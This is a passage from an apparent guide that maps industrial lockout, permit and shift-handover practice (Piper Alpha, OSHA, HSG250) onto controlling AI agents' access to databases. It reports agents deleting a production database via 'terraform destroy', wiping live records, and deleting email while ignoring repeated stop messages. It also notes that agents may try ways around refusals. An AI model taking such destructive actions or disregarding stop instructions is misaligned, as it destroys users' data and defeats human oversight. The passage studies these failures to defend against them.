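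The lockbox could be useful in reverse, to keep the agent from changing data that people need left alone. Suppose finance is closing the month's accounts while the warehouse counts stock, and both need the orders table to stay as it is. Each team places its own hold, and the enforcement point blocks the agent's writes until both teams have lifted theirs. Such a freeze would have protected Lemkin's database without relying on the agent to obey it.

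A lock needs to be harder for an agent to remove than for a worker. OSHA's rule mainly guards against mistakes, and a worker who fetches bolt cutters knows that he may be about to kill someone. An agent can try a dozen ways around a refusal in a minute, and might treat each failure as one more technical problem. A software lock therefore shouldn't leave the agent any means of removing it, such as a forgotten token or a settings file that the agent can edit. Repeated refusals should also stop the run and bring in a person.

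The worker's own interest in finding out whether the lock works doesn't carry over to AI agents. A faulty lock on an agent can go unnoticed for months, as the excessive access on Crane's token did, so somebody has to test it on purpose, for instance by using the agent's credential to try to delete a dummy order.

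## Checking the state of a system before acting on it

A valve padlocked closed can still leak. In one of HSG250's case studies, a permit recorded an acid line as cleared when it was still under pressure, and nothing on the form would have warned the crew. Lockout therefore ends with a verification step, in which someone checks the equipment itself for remaining energy.

### Testing that a machine is dead

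The simplest way to check that the leaking pump is isolated is to press its start button. If the fitter has locked the wrong switch, the motor will start while everyone is still standing clear. Washington State's Administrative Code requires a qualified person to try the controls or otherwise verify that the equipment can't restart.

A motor that stays still may have live wires inside it, so the same rule requires a voltage test on every part that workers will be exposed to. The test must also cover unexpected sources, because a cable can pick up voltage from another one beside it, and power can flow backward into a disconnected circuit from another source.

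A broken voltage tester shows nothing on a live wire, so the wire looks dead. Electricians therefore try the tester on a source they know is live, then on the circuit, then on the live source again in case the tester failed in between. Reliable Plant, a maintenance publication, calls this "live-dead-live" testing. OSHA requires it above 600 volts, and NFPA 70E, an American standard for electrical safety at work, has required it from 50 volts since its 2009 edition.

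Even a good test covers only the parts the electrician tested, at the time they tested them. EFCOG's *Electrical Safety Position/Guidance Paper 2024-01* (2024), from a group of US Department of Energy contractors, describes a further test just before contact, called "test before touch". One reason for it is that the work may have moved to a junction box the first test didn't include.

### Checking for pressure and leaks

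Confirming that a pipe is isolated is harder than confirming that a wire is dead. HSE's *The safe isolation of plant and equipment* (2004), the consultation draft of guidance that HSE published in 2006, explains how to check a pipe. On a hazardous line, operators may close two valves in series and open a small drain between them, called a bleed. If liquid keeps coming out of the bleed, the first valve is leaking. HSE wants each valve tested separately, because the pair can pass a test when only one valve is holding. Each test should use the highest pressure the valve might face during the job and, where possible, apply it in the direction the fluid would push.

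Pressure gauges are good at detecting pressure in a pipe but poor at confirming that there is none. Most are accurate only in the middle of their range, so a gauge built for high pressure may barely move when the pipe still holds enough pressure to spray acid. HSE advises testing the gauge against a known source of pressure first, then opening a vent as a final check that the pressure is gone before anyone breaks into the pipe.

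The vent can also be misleading. If debris has blocked the drain line, nothing will come out even if there is pressure behind the blockage. Mixtures of hydrocarbons and water can form an ice-like plug that holds back pressure during the test and releases it when it melts. A fitter is therefore safer using two checks that would fail for different reasons, such as a gauge and a vent, than repeating the same check.

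Many valves never seal perfectly. HSE has the site decide in advance how much fluid may pass a closed valve in a given time, and extend the shutdown to more of the plant if the valve leaks more than that. If managers go ahead with a known leak, they need a risk assessment for it. Because small leaks tend to grow, they may also need somebody outside the crew who watches the leak and can stop the job. Isolations that last longer than a shift, or that people have left unattended, need proving again. Pressure can also build up when every valve is tight, because liquid left in the pipe can give off vapor (Offshore Norge, *Recommended practice for isolation when working on hydrocarbon systems*, 2018).

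A test can create a hazard. HSE describes a case in which workers opened a valve on a 12-inch gas line to verify the isolation and left the valve open, so gas escaped when the line came back under pressure. The software equivalent is the comparison command that emptied a developer's database in July.

### Each worker's right to check

On a big job, it isn't obvious who should do this checking. A safety consultant asked OSHA whether one supervisor could verify the isolation for everybody during a turnaround at a power plant. The work could involve many trades, with workers hired from the local union hall, and few of them could tell whether all the right devices were locked. The plant held a briefing before each job and used a group lockbox.

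OSHA (1999) said that on complex jobs, the employee with primary responsibility for the group can verify the isolation for everyone. But the employer must tell every worker in the group that they have the right to verify it themselves, and must let anyone who wants to do so. That worker puts a personal lock on the group lockbox, checks the isolation, and then starts work. Somebody has to check each isolating device, so even the primary employee can't rely on hearing the test results at a briefing and seeing that the box is locked.

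Each incoming shift has to verify again, but a worker whose padlock has stayed on the box since their own check doesn't have to repeat the check daily. A second letter, OSHA's *Authorized employees must have the opportunity to verify energy isolation* (2002), states the same principle in its title.

A right to check does little for a new hire who doesn't want to hold up 25 colleagues. British and Norwegian practice puts the burden on the site. HSM's *HSE webinar follow-up*, a trade magazine's questions and answers on isolation, advises firms that send out valve technicians that someone from the site must show the technician there is no leak or pressure before the pipe is opened. Offshore Norge also recommends a demonstration. The area technician opens a valve or tries to start the pump in front of the person who will do the work, and repeats this when crews change. The area technician also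 stays while the crew opens the first flange, to catch anyone working on the wrong equipment. This probably protects more people than OSHA's rule does, because workers don't have to ask for the check.

When several agents share a job, one often passes another a summary of what it found. That summary is equivalent to a briefing, which OSHA's standard doesn't accept as enough to act on. The second agent should query the database itself before acting. The query usually takes less than a second.

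### The gap between checking and acting

The result of a check can be out of date a minute later. When a program acts on an outdated check, programmers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The nightly import could cause one in the orders job by correcting a postcode just after the agent reads it.

Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (August 2025) was the first study of the problem in agents. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments that includes a bank and an office workspace. They dropped the tasks about prompt injection and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66. In 56 of these, a later call depended on information that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since.

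They tried three defenses, with GPT-4o as the main model:

| Defense | How it works | Result on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State monitoring | Software compares the agent's calls with a list of risky pairs and halts on a match | It detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14% in the agent's |
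| Tool fusing | Software combines a risky pair of calls into one operation | The average gap between the calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks |

With all three together, the share of runs containing the flaw fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, the number of runs with the flaw fell only from about eight to five, which could be chance. The study also counts runs in which a change could have done harm, whether or not it did.

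Tool fusing looks like the most useful of the three, but it saves time by making the second call before the model can interpret the first result. That suits jobs where the second step follows mechanically from the first. It doesn't help when a person has to approve the second step.

The problem also affects agents that use websites, because a page can change after the agent has decided what to click and before it clicks. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July review of 39 papers, summarizes a later study that found the problem in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites. Rashidi groups it with several other weaknesses in which a system checks something once and trusts it from then on. The review also describes a similar flaw in early versions of Claude Code, which could run a project's code before the user had said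 whether they trusted the project. Anthropic has since fixed that flaw.

### The record Terraform was working from

On the evening of February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his cloud resources with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes resources to match a written description and records the real resources it manages in a state file. His existing Terraform setup managed the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which held two and a half years of students' work. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate, but he added it to the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

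Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes two problems with a Terraform state file. The first time, the file was missing because Grigorev had left it on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. It began with Amazon's command-line tool, which queries the live account. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the production platform. The agent then said it would use "terraform destroy" instead, because that would be cleaner and simpler. This seemed logical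 to Grigorev, so he let it run.

Terraform deleted the production database, the network and the servers, and the automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon's support staff found one snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) also covered the loss.

Grigorev thought the command would remove the duplicates, but the second state file listed production resources. The file's age wasn't really the problem, since those resources still existed and Terraform could delete them. Even a complete and current file might not have prevented the deletion, because both sites shared one setup and the file would have listed the production database as well.

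Grigorev probably would have avoided the problem if he had used the separate setup that Claude had suggested, or if he had read the list of resources that Terraform prints before it destroys anything. Terraform normally waits for a person to type "yes" under that list, but Grigorev's timeline describes the command as auto-approved. Offshore Norge requires a similar check for paper plans. Anyone who reuses an old isolation plan must verify it again, because the plant may have changed since the last job.

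Grigorev blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent. He now keeps the state file in shared storage, so it is still available when he changes computers, and has turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud. He also reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

### How quickly a check goes out of date

Reading a plan takes time, and the system can change while somebody reads. Suppose the changes that would affect the plan arrive at random, at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that at least one has arrived after t hours is

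P = 1 − exp(−rt)

In the orders job, suppose that customers or staff correct two of the 500 trial postcodes each hour, and that Okafor takes 15 minutes to approve the agent's plan. Then rt is 2 × 0.25, or 0.5, and the chance P that the plan is out of date by the time Okafor approves it is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%.

| Time since the check | Chance that it is out of date |
|---|---|
| 1.77 seconds, the average gap in *Mind the Gap* | 0.1% |
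| 1 minute | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 15% |
| 15 minutes | 39% |
| 1 hour | 86% |

To keep the chance below 5%, Okafor would have to answer within about 90 seconds, which is hardly long enough to read a list of 500 orders. A more careful review takes longer, so the information is more likely to be out of date by the time Okafor answers. The wait for a person matters far more than the model's own delay, so cutting a second or two from the gap between tool calls would make almost no difference to this job.

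The formula assumes that changes are random, and some aren't. The shop's nightly import corrects many postcodes within a few minutes, so a check made just before it will almost certainly go out of date, while one made just after may stay accurate for hours. An attacker can wait for the check and make his change immediately afterward, so even a second or two between the check and the action may be too long.

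### Approving one plan against one version

Okafor could lock the 500 orders while reading, but then customers couldn't correct their addresses. A better method, called optimistic concurrency control, lets the data change but rejects any write that relies on the old data.

Each order carries a version number, which the database raises whenever anything in that order changes. Under a first, read-only grant, the agent reads the 500 orders and produces a plan with one line for each, giving the order number, its version, its postcode and the proposed region. Okafor reads the plan and approves it. The permit for the trial then needs three more entries:

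| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved plan | The file with fingerprint 5d0e91; any write that isn't in it is refused |
| Starting state | The version listed for each order, and version 212 of the table's structure |
| If a version has changed | Refuse the write; the agent rereads the order and submits a new line for approval |

The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the file's contents. If the agent edits the plan after Okafor approves it, the plan's code no longer matches the approved version's, and the enforcement point blocks the writes.

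Suppose the plan puts order 48213, at version 7, in region N2. The write would look like this:

`UPDATE orders SET delivery_region = 'N2' WHERE order_id = 48213 AND version = 7`

If the customer has corrected the postcode in the meantime, the order is at version 8, so no row meets the condition and the database changes nothing. The database checks and writes in one operation, so no other change can happen in between. The other 499 orders go ahead.

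How much the database refuses depends on how many orders each version number covers. With one number for the whole table, a shop that takes an order a minute would change it about 15 times during Okafor's review, and the database would refuse almost every plan. With one number for the 500 orders together, it would refuse 39% of plans. With a number for each order, it would refuse an average of one order for every two plans.

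The agent must not be able to get around a refusal by rereading the version number and retrying with the new one, because that would meet the database's condition but skip the approval. If only the customer's phone number had changed, software could reasonably allow the write without a new approval, because the postcode that Okafor saw would still be correct.

Terraform has a similar feature. It can save a plan to a file, and it won't apply that plan if the state file has changed since. But the state file is Terraform's own record, so Terraform can miss a change that somebody made to a server by hand in Amazon's console. The version number on an order has the same weakness if a program can edit the order without increasing the number. The database should therefore increase the number itself, and not rely on each program to do so.

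### What a matching version can't establish

A matching version shows only that the record hasn't changed since the agent read it. If the customer typed the wrong postcode, the version will match and the parcel will still go to the wrong depot.

Readings of zero deserve particular suspicion, as they do in an industrial plant. Suppose an agent wants to delete a table that seems unused because the access log shows no reads in the past month. The table may be unused, or somebody may have turned logging off. The electrician's method would work here. The agent would read the table and confirm that the log records it, check the log for other reads, and then read the table again to confirm that logging is still on. This wouldn't prove that logging had been on all month, but it would reveal whether logging is off now.

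A version check also passes if the agent has the wrong target. An agent that mistakes the production database for a test copy will read the production version numbers, and they will match. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) classifies Grigorev's loss as a wrong-target case. Among 72 incidents in which agents caused real-world harm, a wrong target was the most common cause, accounting for 23.

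Wang and colleagues also rebuilt many incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. In the rebuilt wrong-target incidents, five current models caused harm in 17–21% of runs, and in none of the control runs. In the rebuilt Replit deletion, the agent has to fix a bug in a demo app whose tests use the same database as the live site. Any careful programmer would run the tests, but doing so wipes the live records, and the models did this in about half of the runs.

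When a warning that named the hazard and its consequence followed each tool output, the harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left it at 83–98%. So the models could avoid the mistake when they were given the relevant fact. But whoever writes the warning has to know about the hazard already, and could usually give the tests a separate database instead.

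The last gap is anything that affects the job but isn't in the versioned record. While Okafor reads the plan, the warehouse might redraw its delivery regions. None of the 500 orders would change, so every write would pass, and some parcels would go to a depot that no longer serves their address. Brandt can cover this case by adding the region list's version to the plan, but there will be others that nobody thought of, just as a plant's drawings may omit a pipe added later.

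One check at the start isn't enough for the outside facts that Brandt does think of, because the trial can run for an hour after Okafor approves it. The enforcement point can check the region list's version again before each batch of 100 orders and stop the run if the version has changed.

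## Shift handover, suspended jobs and permits that affect each other

A shift can check its own work properly and still endanger the next shift by not passing on what it knows. On the evening of July 6, 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve from its pipework. The explosions and fires that followed killed 167 people, making it the deadliest accident in the history of offshore oil.

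### The pump and the missing valve

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which sat for 180 days. Most of the physical evidence had sunk and none of the platform's senior managers had survived, so his account of the first explosion is only the most likely one. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) sets out the sequence he arrived at.

The platform separated condensate, a liquid that is mostly propane, from its gas and pumped the condensate into the oil pipeline to shore. It had two condensate pumps, A and B, and normally ran one with the other on standby. Each had a relief valve to let out liquid if the pressure rose too high. Pump A's relief valve, PSV 504, was on the floor above, about 8 meters higher than the pump and 15 meters away.

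On July 6, pump B was running and pump A was out of service. *Process Safety* (Society of Petroleum Engineers, 2018) lists three jobs planned for pump A that day: routine maintenance, a repair to the coupling, and a test of the relief valve. Only the valve job had begun. A contractor's crew had removed the valve and closed the open end of the pipe with a blind flange. They expected to refit the valve that day, and probably tightened the bolts only by hand. But when the shift ended at 6 p.m., no crane was free to lift the valve back, so they left it for the morning.

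The pump and the valve had separate permits, with no cross-reference between them. The Human Factors 101 web page *Piper Alpha* describes how the maintenance supervisor brought the valve's permit to the control room and found the operators deep in conversation. He wrote "SUSP", for "suspended", on the permit and left it on the desk. During the handover, the outgoing shift discussed the work on the pump but not the valve. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), neither the control room log nor the maintenance log contained any mention of the valve.

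At about 9:45 p.m. pump B stopped, and the operators couldn't restart it. Liquid was building up and could soon have shut down the whole platform. They knew that pump A was down for maintenance but that the work hadn't started, so putting it back into service seemed reasonable. They appear to have reconnected the motor and let condensate into the pump. The condensate leaked from the blind flange on the floor above, where they couldn't see it. As little as 30 kilograms, escaping over half a minute, could have caused the explosion at about 10 p.m. Over the next 80 minutes the fire broke three high-pressure gas lines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived.

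A better handover could have prevented this, but so could other precautions. Nobody had tested the blind flange for leaks or locked pump A's valves shut, so the operators could open the valves by reconnecting an air supply and pressing buttons. SPE argues that a solid plate in the pipework would have prevented the disaster. That seems right, because the operators would have had to find and remove the plate before they could use the pump. In a later civil case, which the law firm CMS describes in *Caledonia North Sea Limited against British Telecommunications Plc and linked appeals*, a court found the contractor and the platform's operator both negligent and held that one of the contractor's employees had failed to fit the flange securely. But the operators' decision to restart makes sense only if they didn't know about the valve, and Cullen blamed their ignorance on the handover and the permit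 system.

### Where the permits were

The safety office on Piper Alpha kept suspended permits and filed them by trade. To find every job affecting pump A, an operator would have had to leave the control room during an emergency, go to the safety office and guess which trades had worked on the pump. Permits for work in progress were also hard to find because crews often kept them in their pockets.

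HSG250 reports that 124 permits were outstanding at one count in February 1988, five months before the disaster (it misprints the year as 1998). If about as many were outstanding in July, reading them at a minute each would have taken about two hours. The operators had about 15 minutes between the failure of pump B and the explosion.

Following the company's procedure could have exposed the problem earlier. It required maintenance and operations staff to meet at the end of the shift, inspect the worksite and sign off the permit together. But the operators were busy with their handover then, so maintenance staff got used to signing the permit and leaving it behind. An operator who inspected PSV 504 at 6 p.m. would have found a plate in place of the valve.

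Handovers had no written procedure, and what people mentioned varied from person to person. "It was a surprise when you found out some things which were going on," one member of staff told the inquiry. The company had a warning in September 1987, when a contract rigger died on the platform. Macleod and Richardson note that his death exposed weaknesses in both the permits and the handovers.

### Rules for suspended work

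HSG250 has a rule for each of these failures, and each rule depends on somebody doing more than filling in a form.

| Failure on Piper Alpha | Rule | What the rule relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Crews kept permits in their pockets | Display them at the worksite and in the control room | People look at the display before they change anything |
| The pump's permit carried no reference to the valve's | Cross-reference permits for jobs that affect each other | Somebody knows which equipment depends on which |
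| Suspended permits were in another office, filed by trade | Keep them on the same system as live ones, and record the state of the plant | The record matches the plant |
| People could leave a suspended job's isolations and openings unchecked | The issuing authority revalidates the permit before the job restarts | The issuing authority goes to look |
| Nobody on the night shift had to pick up the permit on the desk | The incoming issuing authority signs it before work continues | The person signing has read it |

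Revalidation is an important rule, but it wouldn't have prevented the Piper Alpha disaster. The operators were trying to use the pump, not resume the suspended job, and the rule applies only to someone who already knows about the permit. Display and cross-referencing are meant for anyone else who may be about to start a different job or put the equipment back into use.

Requiring someone on the incoming shift to sign each permit helps catch jobs missed in the spoken handover. When the handover is busy, it is easy to forget one job out of twenty, and neither side will notice. The forgotten job's permit will still be unsigned an hour later, when someone can spot it. This works only if all the permits are kept in one place, because nobody will notice a missing signature on a mislaid permit.

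### Passing on a lock

A shift change can also leave equipment unlocked. Suppose the fitter working on the leaking pump takes his padlock off the motor's switch and goes home at 6:00, and his replacement arrives at 6:10. For ten minutes the pump is in pieces and its switch has neither a lock nor a tag. An operator who sees the switch during that time has good reason to think the job is finished.

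The lockout rule requires employers to arrange an orderly transfer of locks or tags between outgoing and incoming workers, as OSHA's *Shift & Personnel Changes* explains, but lets them choose the method. *Shift or Personnel Changes* (1996), part of a US Department of Energy standard, describes one. The two workers go around the equipment together and verify the isolation. At each switch or valve, the incoming worker attaches a new tag, then the outgoing worker removes the old one and hands over the keys. The device stays protected throughout, and the incoming worker sees it in person.

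Where a site controls the locks centrally, DOE has each worker or crew sign off at the end of the shift, while the site keeps control of the lockout. Before incoming crews start, they check that the protection is adequate, and a supervisor must give them a new authorization. This takes longer than letting the previous day's authorization continue, but it ensures that the supervisor knows which crews are working.

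An agent handover has to reverse part of this sequence, with the system revoking the outgoing agent's grant before it activates the incoming agent's. Padlocks should overlap because they protect people only while they are on, but overlapping grants could let two agents write to the same table. A pause between the two grants delays the work but puts nobody at risk. Freezes that protect the data from agents should still overlap, as padlocks do, and the outgoing human issuer should stay responsible until the incoming one has accepted the job.

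### Handovers in agent work

Agents don't go home at 6 p.m., but their work changes hands often, and sometimes nobody notices.

A long session is one example, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, the software typically has the model write a summary, then drops much of the original conversation. Programmers call this compaction. The same model carries on with the same tools and access, but it has only the summary and whatever text the software kept as a record of the earlier work, much like a new shift that has read the log but never met the previous shift.

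Resuming an old session causes the opposite problem, because the agent may have too much old information. If an engineer stops a session on Monday and reopens it on Thursday, Monday's query results are still in the conversation with nothing to show that they are three days old, so the model can easily treat them as current.

An agent can also pass part of its task to a sub-agent, another run of a model with its own instructions. The sub-agent usually starts with whatever the first agent wrote for it. If the user said "don't touch paid orders" and the agent left this out, the sub-agent does not receive that instruction.

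The human supervisor can also change. Brandt starts a job and goes on leave, and a colleague finds a yes/no prompt on the screen to continue with the remaining orders. The colleague clicks yes, knowing roughly what Brandt was doing, just as the night shift on Piper Alpha knew roughly what was happening to pump A.

### An instruction lost in a summary

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction".

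Yue tried to stop the agent by message. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, according to a description of the exchange that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces with her account. The agent continued to issue commands, one of them with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. She finally ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (Fortune, 2026).

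How much she lost is unclear. Fortune reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it tried to delete emails. That compaction was the cause is also her own inference. When somebody suggested that other instructions had made the agent too eager, she replied that she had already deleted every "be proactive" line she could find, but might have missed one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes this reply. Compaction is still a plausible explanation, because the agent had followed the same instruction for weeks in an inbox too small to trigger compaction.

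A summary is likely to keep what the agent has found and what it plans to do next. A prohibition is easier to lose, because it may be one sentence from the start of the session that nobody has mentioned since. And the next summary can't restore it if the original text is gone. Suppose each compaction keeps a given instruction with probability s. If the losses are independent, the chance that the instruction survives n compactions is

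P = sⁿ

If s is 95%, the instruction has a 77% chance of surviving five compactions and a 60% chance of surviving ten. The real value of s must vary a lot with the model and the wording, but even a good summarizer becomes unreliable over a session that lasts days.

A summary can also widen an approval. If Okafor approves the regions for 500 trial orders, the agent might write "Okafor has approved the regions", which would seem to cover all 180,000. Zhou and Zhang warn that a summary can mix an approval with ordinary observations, so nobody can tell what the person approved. They suggest linking each statement in a summary to its evidence and recording which decisions each source may influence.

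Software can easily fix part of this by keeping the permit outside the conversation and reinserting it word for word after every compaction. That would have preserved Yue's instruction, although the instruction would still have been only a tag. It would have been safer to let the agent read and label mail but require a separate grant for deletion. Yue also needed a way to stop the agent that didn't depend on it reading her messages. If she could have suspended its access from her phone, the mail server would have refused the next deletion.

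Her test inbox was an inadequate test because it left out the handover. Before giving an agent a large job, somebody should run it on enough data to trigger several compactions and check whether it still stays within its limits.

### Why a paused agent is like a suspended permit

A permit is suspended when the work has stopped but nobody has cancelled the permit, so its isolations may still be in place. On Piper Alpha, the job had stopped with a pipe open. A paused agent can similarly leave work unfinished on a live system. Its credential still works, a database column may be half filled, and a command it sent before the pause may still be running. A dashboard that lists only active agents would show none of this.

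After a pause, the agent may resume as if nothing had changed, even though somebody may have withdrawn the grant, altered the table or finished the job by hand. HSG250's rule on revalidation fits this case well. The pause should suspend the agent's access, and a person should check the system before restoring access. An engineer's lunch break alone shouldn't require this check, so the software could apply the rule only when a pause outlasts the shift or somebody changes the target during it.

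The other danger, which destroyed Piper Alpha, is that someone with no part in the paused job causes harm or gets hurt. Suppose the orders job stops halfway for the night. A programmer at the warehouse who has heard that the new column is coming sees "delivery_region" in the table, finds plausible values in the first hundred rows and turns on automatic sorting. Half the parcels then have no region. Checks on the agent's calls can't prevent this, because the agent isn't making any while the job is paused.

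Suspending access also doesn't settle whether a request went through if its reply never arrived. Zhou and Zhang would keep a record of that request, with its outcome marked unknown, until the service confirms what happened.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

When one agent hands work to another, the second should receive no more authority than the first has, and preferably less. Research systems enforce this with the credential itself. One of those in Zhou and Zhang's survey, CAPMAS, uses macaroons, tokens that anyone can restrict further but nobody can loosen. The service that issues the token has a secret key, k, and computes a signature from it. Each added restriction, c, produces a new signature from the previous one:

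sig₀ = HMAC(k, id)

sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

HMAC turns a key and a text into a short code, which serves as the token's signature, and nobody can feasibly run it backward. An agent with a token for the orders table can add "only orders 1 to 100" and give the restricted token to a sub-agent. To remove that restriction, the sub-agent would need the earlier signature, which it never received. The service recalculates the signature from the key k and rejects a token whose restrictions don't match its signature.

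This guarantees that authority shrinks along the chain, but not that the resulting scope fits the task. CAPMAS chooses the scope by semantically matching the task to the available permissions, so it can still choose the wrong scope.

Totals are a separate problem. In an example from the survey, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item, and it delegates to two purchasing agents that may each buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user ends up with two items. If the whole task may use an amount B, and each sub-agent i may use bᵢ, the system has to ensure that

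b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

The usual solution is for each sub-agent to reserve part of the shared limit before buying anything. The system checks the limit and makes the reservation in one indivisible step, so two sub-agents can't both take the last item. A retry should carry the same identifier as the original request, so that the service can recognize it and not act twice. This works well with ordinary programs, but an agent's retries are harder to recognize. After a timeout, the agent may split the request, change the arguments or switch to another tool, and the new attempt then looks like a new purchase.

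Withdrawing authority is also more complicated, because a sub-agent can work for two agents that have each given it access. A system called VERA lets such a shared agent keep its access while at least one valid chain of authorization remains. With a group lockbox, by contrast, one remaining padlock keeps the machine off. VERA's rule avoids interrupting work that is still authorized, but if Okafor withdraws the grant for the orders job after finding a mistake, the sub-agent shouldn't be able to continue that job under someone else's grant. For changes to live data, each grant should therefore name its task, and withdrawing the grant should end that task for every sub-agent.

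The sub-agent also needs to distinguish instructions from the rest of the handover. Another system in the survey, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels, so a customer's text can't reach the next agent as an instruction. The separation would be useful even without an attacker, because the user's limits would no longer be easy to miss among hundreds of findings.

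### A register of live grants

A company with a few dozen agents needs the equivalent of a permit board, a register of every grant issued but not yet closed, including suspended ones. Most records of agent activity are organized by session or by user, which is like filing permits by trade, so they are useful for finding out what Brandt's agent did. Somebody about to change the orders table needs to find the open grants that affect it without having to know who holds them.

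So the register should be arranged by resource. Looking up the orders table should bring up all the grants that affect it, whoever holds them. That includes grants on other resources, because the valve that mattered on Piper Alpha had its own number and was on another floor. Let W be the set of things a job changes, and R the set of things it relies on. Two jobs need a cross-reference if

(W₁ ∩ W₂) ∪ (W₁ ∩ R₂) ∪ (R₁ ∩ W₂) ≠ ∅

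They need one if they change the same thing, or if either changes something the other relies on. Programmers use the same test to decide whether two pieces of code can safely run at once. The valve job changed PSV 504, and running pump A relied on PSV 504, so the test would have linked them.

A set of 124 open permits contains 7,626 possible pairs, far too many for a control room to compare but trivial for a computer. Knowing what each job relies on is harder. A database can list the programs that read a table, but not the spreadsheet that somebody in finance fills from it every month. The register will miss such links until a person adds them, so it is worth asking at every handover who else uses the data.

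The enforcement point should also accept only credentials that belong to a grant in the register. If an engineer can give an agent a password without making an entry, people will soon learn that the register is incomplete and stop checking it. The enforcement point should update each grant's status automatically when the grant expires or the agent stops.

### Handing over the orders job

Suppose the trial on 500 orders went well, and at 15:30 Okafor issued a second grant for the other 179,500, in batches of 100. By 18:00 the agent is about halfway through, and Brandt and Okafor are going home. A colleague, M. Sato, will be in charge of the database in the morning. Okafor has the agent stop after its current batch and suspends the grant, which makes the enforcement point block further writes.

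Before writing the entry, Okafor has to find out what state the table is in. The agent has sent 896 batches and received 895 replies. A query shows that all 100 orders in the last batch have a region, so that batch went through. Another 450 orders still have no region because customers or staff changed them after the agent read them, and the database rejected the outdated writes. The counts come from the database, not from the agent's summary.

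| Field | Entry at 18:00 on December 8 | Why the register has it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Database 9e41c7, table 16482 ("orders") | Anyone about to change or use the table can find the job |
| Holder and task | Agent run started by L. Brandt; fill in "delivery_region" | Shows whose work it is, and which task ends if somebody withdraws the grant |
| Issuer | R. Okafor until M. Sato signs | Somebody is always responsible |
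| Status | Suspended; no writes allowed | A stopped job stays visible |
| State of the data | 89,650 orders filled, 450 refused, 89,900 not yet tried | The next shift can compare this with the table |
| Still active | No commands running; lease released; credential disabled | Shows what could still change the table |
| Sub-agents | None | Their access would have to end too |
| Affects | Warehouse sorting: do not use the column yet | Warns people who aren't part of the job |
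| Affected by | The nightly import, which corrects postcodes | The plan may be out of date by morning |
| To restart | New plan for the remaining orders; Sato checks and signs | The old approval doesn't carry over |

The line about the warehouse is only a tag, and a programmer in a hurry might not read it. Okafor can back it up by denying the sorting program permission to read the column until the job is complete.

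The import is the most awkward entry. It runs overnight and corrects several thousand postcodes. Some belong to orders that the agent hasn't reached, and the version check will block any writes based on the old postcodes. Others belong to orders that already have a region, which may now be wrong. The version check won't catch those errors, because no one is trying to write to those orders. Both programs worked correctly and had permission, and the error comes only from the combination of the two jobs. Sato learns of it from the cross-reference.

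In the morning Sato repeats the query and gets the same three totals. Sato then lists the filled orders that the import has changed. The agent can't fix these under the existing permit, which allows it to write only where the region is still empty, so Sato writes a separate grant for them. The import also needs to be changed, or it will produce more wrong regions every night.

Brandt starts the agent in a new session. The software gives it the permit and the register entry, but not yesterday's conversation. The agent rereads the remaining orders and submits a new plan. Sato compares 50 of its lines with the postcodes, checks that the list of regions hasn't changed, and signs. Okafor's responsibility ends when Sato signs, and the enforcement point issues a new credential only after that.

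## Closing a job, removing leftover locks and undoing damage

The morning after the handover, the agent works through the remaining orders and reports that it has finished. Sato has to decide whether the job is really over and when the warehouse may use the new column. A plant's rules for hand-back help with both decisions. If some regions turn out to be wrong, though, Sato can restore yesterday's copy of the data, which a plant manager can't do with a pump.

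### Three confirmations at hand-back

HSG250 calls for three separate confirmations at hand-back. The performing authority states that the work is done. The issuing authority verifies that the crew has left the plant safe. Then the person who runs the plant, usually the area authority, accepts the equipment back.

In HSG250's fifth case study, one fitter returned the permit while another was still working on the open pipe, so the paperwork showed the job as finished. An issuing authority who checked the site would have found the second fitter still there.

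Under OSHA's group lockout rules, the first fitter could still have returned the permit too early, but the second fitter's personal padlock would have kept the lockbox shut.

Before the locks come off, OSHA requires a check that nobody has left tools in the machine, that its parts are intact and that everyone is clear. Someone must then tell the people who use the machine that the locks are off before anyone starts it. OSHA's sample procedure adds a check that the controls are in neutral, presumably because a motor left switched on would start as soon as power returned.

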